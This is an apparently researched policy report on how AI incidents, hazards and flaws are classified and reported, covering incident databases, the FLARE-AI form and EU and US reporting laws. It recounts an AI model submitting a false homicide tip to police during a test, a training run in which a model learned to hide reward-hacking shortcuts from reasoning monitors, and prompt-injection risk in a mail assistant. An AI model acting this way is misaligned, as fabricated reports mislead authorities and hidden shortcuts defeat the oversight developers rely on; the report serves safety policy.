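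The Philadelphia police did not know that Anthropic's Claude had submitted a false homicide tip to their unsolved murder website until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the records listed it as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to the police.

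This is an incident in the AIID's terms, because a false witness statement in a murder case is clearly a "near harm event". The harm still counts as near even though the site handled the tip as junk, because the model did everything needed to mislead detectives and only that safeguard, which was outside Anthropic's control, stopped it.

The OECD would most likely classify the same event as a hazard, because it requires actual harm for an incident and nobody has reported any. However, it counts psychological harm, including harm caused indirectly, and the police pointed out that such cases involve "grieving families". If the news coverage seriously distressed a relative of the victim, the hazard would become an incident months after the test had ended, even if the model had done nothing more.

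AVID would have no obvious place for the event itself. A suitable AVID entry would describe the conditions behind it: an AI agent with live internet access, a task that encouraged it to make things up, and no check before it submitted a form. Those conditions lie partly in the test and partly in the model, and Anthropic has acted on both by modifying its training and suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. AIAAIC could list the event without much debate, since the police complained publicly and national media covered it.

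It is harder to say whether the case is a separate incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, has a separate category for cases in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government site. If the same model and the same causes were involved, the AIID could file that case as a variant. But Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems and partly because the organisations had asked it to. Those are good reasons, but without this information editors cannot tell whether the case is a variant or a new incident.

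For 81 days, none of the four collections could have contained the Philadelphia case unless Anthropic had submitted it. The police had the tip in their records, but nothing in them had alerted the police that an AI model had written it. A search of news outlets finds such an event only after the company responsible has chosen to disclose it.

### A training error with no attacker

Google disclosed a different kind of problem on 13 October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Developers read this text to see how a model reached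 its result.

Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only its reasoning would have thought the training was working well. However, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The mistake made the shortcuts harder to see, which is worse in one respect than leaving them alone. Google cited it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

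This case involves no outside attacker or exploit. The OECD's definition fits it well because it covers development as well as use and names training as a possible source of hazards. Harm is also plausible, since a monitor that relies on the reasoning would miss more of the shortcuts, and a customer might then install code that had never really passed its tests.

The error would be awkward to report on the OECD's form, though, because the form has a field for the type of harm and the error did not point towards any particular type. The error removed a warning sign that developers use against many kinds of harm, so "other" may be the only accurate answer.

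The AIID could list the error as an issue if somebody alleged that it might lead to harm. AVID could record it as a hazard, although it affected a training process rather than a product with a version number. That distinction would not matter to another developer, who could make the same mistake with a different model. AIAAIC would probably not list the error unless people started to argue about it.

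The table applies each collection's terms to both cases. It does not record decisions by their editors.

| Collection | Deciding words | False tip to the police | Error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | "near harm event" for an incident; "yet to occur or be detected" for an issue | Incident | Issue, if someone alleges a harm |
| OECD | "leads to" for an incident; "could plausibly lead to" for a hazard | Hazard, as a near miss | Hazard |
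| AVID | "Vulnerability, Hazard" | Only the conditions behind it | Probably a hazard |
| AIAAIC | "Incidents and Controversies" | Incident or controversy | Nothing without a public dispute |

A count of "AI incidents" could therefore include or omit the Philadelphia tip, depending on the definition used. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Like the AIID's definition, its working definition includes events that could have caused harm but did not. Some laws use other definitions.

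### What aviation does with near misses

The AIID explicitly drew inspiration from aviation, which has far more near-miss reports. McGregor and colleagues note that operators in the United States must always report accidents, while reporting lesser incidents is voluntary unless an authority demands it. A voluntary system needs to give people a reason to report their own mistakes.

The best-known solution is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of close calls, often ones they caused. NASA's analysts can telephone a reporter to clear up the details. They then remove identifying information and add the account to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, generally does not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of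 accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly.

Pilots are willing to report incidents to NASA because it conceals their identities, and it publishes what happened so that other pilots can learn from it. An AI database could easily copy the reporting form, but it would be harder to reproduce the conditions that make people willing to fill it in.

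The most important missing condition is a trusted recipient who knows the reporter's identity and keeps it secret. Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems they compared allow anonymous reports. The AIID is one of them, but anonymity is weaker than NASA's arrangement because an editor cannot contact a reporter who left no name. The OECD's framework requires submitters to give information about themselves, including their role and affiliation, which an engineer who had noticed an error like Google's would reasonably hesitate to provide.

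None of the four collections is a regulator, so none can waive a penalty either. McGregor and colleagues suggested that governments could offer such waivers for reports in a lower tier, so that companies would disclose first and sort out the classification later. That seems a sensible use for the "issue" category. The waivers would need limits like aviation's, or companies could report serious harm as an "issue" to escape a fine.

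Removing names also protects reporters less when few organisations do the work. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft on similar routes, so an account of a near collision rarely identifies its author. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a report of a misplaced penalty in a large training run would narrow the source to perhaps half a dozen companies, and colleagues might identify the engineer at once. The database could publish such reports in batches or after a delay, but it would have to leave out some of the detail that makes a lesson useful.

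Pilots also usually know when they have had a near miss. They see the other aircraft, and controllers use fixed minimum distances between aircraft. There is no comparable standard for telling a harmless error by an AI agent from a close call, and often nobody is watching. Anthropic could at least trace the false tip to its own test. A company that keeps poorer records of what its agents do would have nothing to report, however strong the promise of confidentiality.

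Finally, publishing a lesson about fog or a misread instrument adds no danger, but an attacker can learn from an account of how an agent got around a restriction. Such accounts need to stay private at first, and perhaps to leave out some details permanently, as Anthropic's October report did. Google's training error needed neither precaution, because an attacker gains almost nothing from hearing about it, and any company that trains a model can use it to check where its own penalties apply.

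## One reporting form for every kind of AI flaw

The reviewer who noticed the mail assistant's design would have to report it as a vulnerability to a CNA, an abuse risk to Google and an issue to the AI Incident Database. Any of them could reject the report as the wrong kind of problem. Since 2024, a loose group of researchers has worked on a process in which recipients accept reports of every kind of problem and sort them afterwards.

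### Measuring a model against its own documentation

Cattell and colleagues proposed the word "flaw" in 2024 because many serious problems, such as bias against one group of users, don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer states the intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for. Intent covers the model's purpose and, ideally, measurable targets, such as a malware detector's maximum false alarm rate. Scope lists the known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

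The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one product and acceptable in another. That suits AI models, which people build for very different purposes, but it lets developers set the standard that others judge them by. One of the paper's sample scope statements reads, "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." The mail company could copy that sentence into its card and reject the reviewer's report.

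Cattell and colleagues included two safeguards. If enough customers use a model for something its card doesn't mention, that use comes into scope. If the developer rejects a report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer won't show the finder.

But a finder must submit at least one sample input, along with output the model should not have produced. The reviewer of the mail assistant has neither. The 2024 proposal accepted reports of new kinds of harm but still required a demonstration.

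### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas tried out the idea on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Each report had to show a significant problem, support it with evidence and explain how it contradicted the model card, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims that no model could meet.

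Reviewers sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the participant had shown one more example of a known failure instead of a systematic problem. During the first day, the organisers added $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 rewards for systematic failures. By the end of that day, they had excluded jailbreaks from the $50 tier because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer, frustrated at first that single prompts didn't count, learned to build systematic cases and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid.

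Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card seemed to support using OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes got it wrong. The reviewers responded by changing the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who cited invented cases in court. The change may help people who read model cards, but it left the model unchanged. Developers also have little reason to make broad claims about a model if they can resolve a flaw by narrowing those claims.

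Some reports turned out to be about how the organisers had connected OLMo to a separate filter. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse. A fixed refusal would have been safer, but participants couldn't see this arrangement. The mail assistant has a similar problem because the danger comes from connecting a normal model to a mailbox. A report that named only the model would leave that out.

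The trial did not test independent judging. Longpre and colleagues later described the panel as independent, but McGregor and colleagues call it a "vendor panel" and staffed it from OLMo's own safety programme. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases. The trial is good evidence that hackers can learn to write useful flaw reports, but it provides little evidence about whether outsiders could settle a dispute with an unwilling company.

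### From a standard report to FLARE-AI

In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a way to get reports of AI flaws to everyone who needs them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the plan. People who find flaws would use one standard report, which should state how often any bad outputs occur. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, since terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" can deter honest research. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to all the affected companies and decide how long a sensitive flaw should stay private.

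Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that people who found flaws had been either emailing the developer and hearing nothing more or shaming the company on social media, neither of which ensured a repair.

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, implements the standard report as a working website and does part of the work proposed for the centre. To design it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

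| Feature | Result for the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Accept anonymous reports | 3 |
| Allow public disclosure | 9 |
| Share reports or coordinate with other organisations | 8 |
| Give guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 |
| Total fields on the form | 7 to 53 |
| Required fields | 4 to 20 |

The longest form belongs to MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. Its 53 fields cover 19 kinds of information, while the OECD's 29 fields cover 21. Developers said they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or someone else's product, but most forms collect only the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has made the flaw public or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for setting priorities.

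In the consultation, finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail. The compromise was a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, which shows reporters only the questions that apply to their case.

### Three questions and four kinds of report

A reporter starts by answering yes or no to three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
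3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers "yes" to the third question, the site stops the normal submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Even possessing the evidence may be a crime, so an ordinary report could put both the sender and the recipient in legal trouble.

The other two answers lead to four types of report. Longpre and colleagues don't set out which answers produce which type, but the names fit only one arrangement:

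| | Nobody could misuse it | Someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| No harm so far | Hazard report | Vulnerability report |
| Harm has occurred | Real-world incident | Security incident report |

The type determines the later questions, such as what access an attacker would need. At the end, the reporter downloads a file that software can also read and chooses who should get it. The site suggests recipients based on the answers, including the developer of any model the reporter named.

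For the mail assistant, the answers are no, yes and no, so the reviewer files a vulnerability report. The product description has enough detail to fill in the required fields. If the site has a field for what an attacker needs, the reviewer can enter "the customer's email address." Steps to reproduce the problem are optional, so the reviewer can file the report without an exploit, which Anthropic's bounty would not allow.

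Someone still has to decide later whether the report describes a vulnerability. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC staff review incoming reports and can issue CVE IDs if they have the "reasonable evidence" that the CVE rules require. These specialists could still refuse an ID, but they would do so after reading the report. They could also check whether rival assistants have the same weakness, which a single finder rarely has time to do.

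### Can the malicious-actor question do the sorting?

Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and separate them only by profession, so the second question is the only way to distinguish them. It works for clear cases. For example, nobody outside Google could have used the misplaced training penalty against anyone, so that error is a hazard.

The mail assistant is harder to classify. Suppose a customer reports that it misread a note and almost sent a confidential file to the wrong person. No attacker is involved, so the customer answers "no" and files a hazard report. The reviewer, worried about strangers' emails, answers "yes" about the same unsupervised sending. An approval step would fix both problems, yet the two reports could go to different people. In the paper's examples of automatic routing, security vulnerabilities go to CERT/CC and reports of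 harm that has already occurred go to incident databases, but no destination is given for hazards, so the customer would have to choose recipients by hand.

The word "could" also makes it easy to answer "yes". A chatbot that flatters its users seems to involve no attacker until someone imagines a fraudster sending victims to it. A security researcher will think of the fraudster sooner than a nurse would, so the question, like the definitions, partly sorts reports by the reporter's profession.

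The form's question about harm is not much more reliable. The paper's sample report closely matches a 2024 experiment that extracted a language model's last layer with OpenAI's approval, yet the sample records real-world harm. One could argue that OpenAI lost confidential information, but a later count of FLARE-AI "incidents" may include authorised experiments along with injuries.

Transluce uses a stricter test. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious actors meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a feasible technical fix. The mail assistant would probably pass because the company can add an approval step, but flattery would not. This test separates the cases better, but it needs trained staff to apply it, and Transluce uses the result to decide how much warning a developer gets. On FLARE-AI, a reporter who answers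 the malicious-actor question wrongly mostly just sees some irrelevant questions. That question is good enough for choosing what to ask next, but it shouldn't determine who receives a report or how long they keep it private.

### Floods and leaks

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says such projects have to manage a flood of reports, many of them not serious (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). Ordinary software already has this problem. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-generated reports overloading security teams.

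FLARE-AI could worsen the flood of reports because it makes them easier to send. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. That wastes a careful researcher's time, but it also discourages people with little to report. If one worthless submission reaches 12 organisations and each spends half an hour on it, they lose six hours of staff time in total.

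After DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues recommended filtering reports by the sender's track record. This is hard to combine with anonymous reporting, because an anonymous sender has no track record. Security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues suggested using software to detect near-duplicate reports. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so each recipient would probably have to run such software on its own collection. Neither difficulty justifies returning to a dozen incompatible forms, but recipients will need more staff or better filters before they invite reports from the general public.

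The decision not to store reports also answers an objection that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Without one, a thief has to break into a recipient's system, though every extra recipient adds another possible target. If each of 12 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. That risk hardly matters for the mail assistant, but for a universal jailbreak it is a good reason to send the prompts only to developers who can test them. Longpre and colleagues plan a similar arrangement, in which developers receive full technical details and incident databases receive only public information.

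### Evidence and adoption

No evidence yet shows that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster. Longpre and colleagues tested whether people could fill in the form by having security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They then corrected confusing terms and added "unknown" as an answer, but left the form's effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Arora and colleagues' finding that disclosure speeds up patches may not apply to FLARE-AI, because they studied public disclosure and a FLARE-AI report can stay private. A better test would compare how many affected developers hear of a flaw, and how long they take to fix it, with and without the shared form.

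According to Zhu and colleagues, the site launched as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. Developers including Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, which is a much smaller commitment than acting on the reports.

Chowdhury's other concern was that a reporting scheme needs credible, authoritative organisations behind it. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 could provide that backing. Knight reports that the bill would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. Members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on the bill.

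Antipov (2026) reported in August, in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*, that the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, had introduced SAFE, a global platform for exchanging information about AI incidents and near misses. FLARE-AI's directory already lists 15 places to report an AI problem, and SAFE will give finders one more to consider unless the two projects exchange reports.

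## What the law requires developers to report before harm occurs

Using FLARE-AI or SAFE is voluntary, but several laws in Europe and the United States now require companies to report certain events to a government body, sometimes within 24 hours. Almost all of these events involve an attack or actual harm, so a company can know about a weakness like the mail assistant's for years without having to report it.

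### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and hardware products that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. The text published by the European Union contains three definitions, each narrower than the last:

- A *vulnerability* is a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat".
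- An *exploitable vulnerability* is one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions".
- An *actively exploited vulnerability* is one for which there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission.

Manufacturers have to report a vulnerability only if it is actively exploited. Demonstrating that it can be exploited is not enough, and the Act's preamble says that vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing "should not be subject to mandatory notification". OX Security ran commands on six live services, but a similar test today would not by itself require a report, because a well-meaning researcher is not a malicious actor.

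Suppose the mail company sells its assistant in the EU as an app. An assistant used only through a website may fall outside the Act, which covers online processing as part of a product. Logs showing that strangers' messages had made customers' assistants send mail would trigger the reporting deadline, even if no customer had lost anything. A reviewer's warning about the design would not trigger it, nor would a successful test on the researcher's own account.

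The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* would then require the company to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, so it might never be due for a weakness that nobody can correct.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, which can include incidents that have only raised the risk of harm. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. The manufacturer must report this even if no customer has installed the code yet. But some event must have raised the risk, and a decision to let an assistant send mail unsupervised does not count as an incident.

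Manufacturers send reports to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where they have their main establishment, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The reports are confidential, and the CSIRT can delay sharing them with its counterparts in other countries, for example while coordinated disclosure is under way. Once the vulnerability is fixed, ENISA should add it to a European database if the manufacturer agrees.

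### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD defines an AI incident in similar words, but the AI Act has no matching duty to report what the OECD calls a hazard, which is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

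A demonstrated weakness or an increased risk is therefore not enough to require a report. Loss of control counts only if it leads to one of the four outcomes, though nobody has to be injured. The European Commission says the duty aims to "detect risks early", but detection is early only for people the same fault has not yet affected.

AI CERTs gives the deadlines as two days for widespread infringements or damage to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious outcomes. Reports go to national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will also receive some after this year's amendments, because it now supervises systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model.

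Those amendments also changed the timetable. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, delayed high-risk obligations by fixed periods, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably lead to few reports before those dates.

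Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives signatories between two days, for disrupted infrastructure, and 15 days, for most other serious harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and a model copying its own weights outside the developer's control.

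### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have nearly identical definitions of a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers brought closer to California's law in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, any of four things counts:

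1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

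A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to these states as a critical safety incident, although it would have to report it within five days under the EU's Code. The developer also does not have to report to these states when a model escapes its control without injuring anyone, unless the model causes damage on a catastrophic scale or its deception meets the fourth test.

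That fourth criterion is the only one that can be met when risk has increased but no harm has occurred. It excludes anything a model does in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers therefore don't have to report every successful evaluation, but these evaluations are also where they are most likely to catch a model deceiving them.

Google's training error shows how narrow the test is. The model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, which arguably deceived anyone monitoring its reasoning, and nobody had designed the training run to produce this behavior. Google would probably still not have had to report it, because cheating on tasks does little to show a greater risk to 50 lives. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify either, because it injured nobody and the model misled the police rather than its developer, Anthropic.

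California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A developer in California could perhaps argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended, which would be much harder to argue in the other two states.

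All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A dangerous weakness alone doesn't trigger this deadline, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), links to a confidential portal for these reports. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

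| Rule | Is a demonstrated weakness enough? | Is loss of control without injury enough? | Is a raised risk enough? | First report due | Recipient | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Only through an attack or a severe security incident | Only after a severe security incident | 24 hours | National CSIRT and ENISA | No, but fixed vulnerabilities can enter a database |
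| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Only if another listed harm follows | No | 2 to 15 days | National authority, sometimes the AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, if the model copies out its own weights | No | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | No | Only with catastrophic damage or qualifying deception | Only with deception outside a test | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
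| New York RAISE Act | No | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No; anonymised yearly summary by 2029 |

### A hazard that nobody has exploited

None of these rules would require the mail company to report its assistant's design. The CRA's reporting duty doesn't apply because nobody has exploited the design. A mail assistant is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act. The state laws don't apply to a company that builds its product on somebody else's model.

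If a frontier developer sold the assistant itself, it might have to describe the hazard in a published document. All three state laws require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, though the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028. With each new model, these developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

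Few design hazards could cause more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident. If hijacking the assistant cost each victim $5,000, one incident would have to hit more than 200,000 customers to pass that amount. Even for a hazard that large, developers only have to describe their approach in a framework, and they can summarize results without describing each weakness behind them. They may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must generally explain why.

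The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't announce that its model is safe from a catastrophic misuse that it knows to be likely. The developer may stay silent about smaller hazards.

The closest thing to a hazard report in the state laws is a summary that large developers must send to the state, by default every three months, even if no incident has occurred. It covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The requirement doesn't cover products that customers use. The public never sees these summaries. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from what developers must disclose publicly.

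Employees can also report dangers to the state. Illinois protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The state could therefore learn of a large enough hazard before any harm occurs, even when the company has no incident to report.

In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks. They must publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce those risks. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act states that anyone should be able to report any vulnerability or near miss voluntarily, so the reviewer of the mail assistant could already report its weakness to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT).

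From December 2027, the CRA will also require products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. An assistant that follows instructions in strangers' emails could well fail that requirement, because an attacker could use the weakness under ordinary conditions. The company would then have to fix the product before selling it, but wouldn't have to tell anyone about the weakness.

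### Should developers have to report hazards?

SB 53's findings give a reason to require more reporting before harm occurs. The legislature wrote that reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", yet three of the four tests are met only after harm has occurred. A warning at that point is too late for the first victims, and it may never come if nobody notices the harm.

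A regulator that received hazard reports from several companies could also see that they shared a weakness, which no single company can see from its own products. A duty to report would protect honest companies too, because at present a mail company that warns its customers may lose them to a rival whose assistant has the same design but whose website doesn't mention the weakness.

The main objection to a duty to report hazards is that it gives companies a reason not to look for them, since a company can only report what it knows. The CRA's reporting duty already depends on knowledge. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited vulnerabilities. But a company can't easily stay ignorant of an attack, because a customer's complaint or a news story also starts the reporting period. A design hazard rarely causes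 complaints before somebody exploits it, so a company that never tests for one could remain ignorant for years.

How much a duty to report discourages testing depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs $50,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a serious hazard. If left alone, the hazard has a one in ten chance of costing the company $3 million. If finding it lets the company prevent that loss, the test is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $3 million = $60,000, so the company runs it. If the company must also report any hazard it finds, and each report costs $1 million in legal work, delays and lost sales, the expected cost of testing rises to $50,000 + 0.2 × $1 million = $250,000, and the company stops. It would still test if its own possible loss were $30 million, because the test would then be worth $600,000. This suggests that the duty would discourage testing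 most where the harm falls on customers and the company pays little for it.

One answer is to require companies to look for weaknesses. Large frontier developers must already assess catastrophic risks, and from 2028 Illinois will require yearly independent audits of whether they comply with the state's framework and transparency rules. A developer will find it harder to remain deliberately ignorant when an auditor will ask what it tested. Smaller companies such as the mail company have no such obligation, and extending audits to all of them would be expensive.

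Attackers would also want to steal a register of hazards. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the EU's collection of exploited, often unfixed vulnerabilities "an extraordinary target". Design hazards would stay on such a list longer than those vulnerabilities, since many have no complete fix. The bigger practical problem is probably that a reporting duty as broad as the OECD's definition of a hazard would overwhelm regulators.

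A duty modelled on the states' quarterly summaries would avoid much of this. Companies would report confidentially, on a fixed schedule, the serious hazards they had found and what they had done about them. They would face no penalty merely for finding one. If this cut the cost of a report from $1 million to $20,000, the expected cost of the test in the example would be $54,000, and the company would still have a reason to run it.
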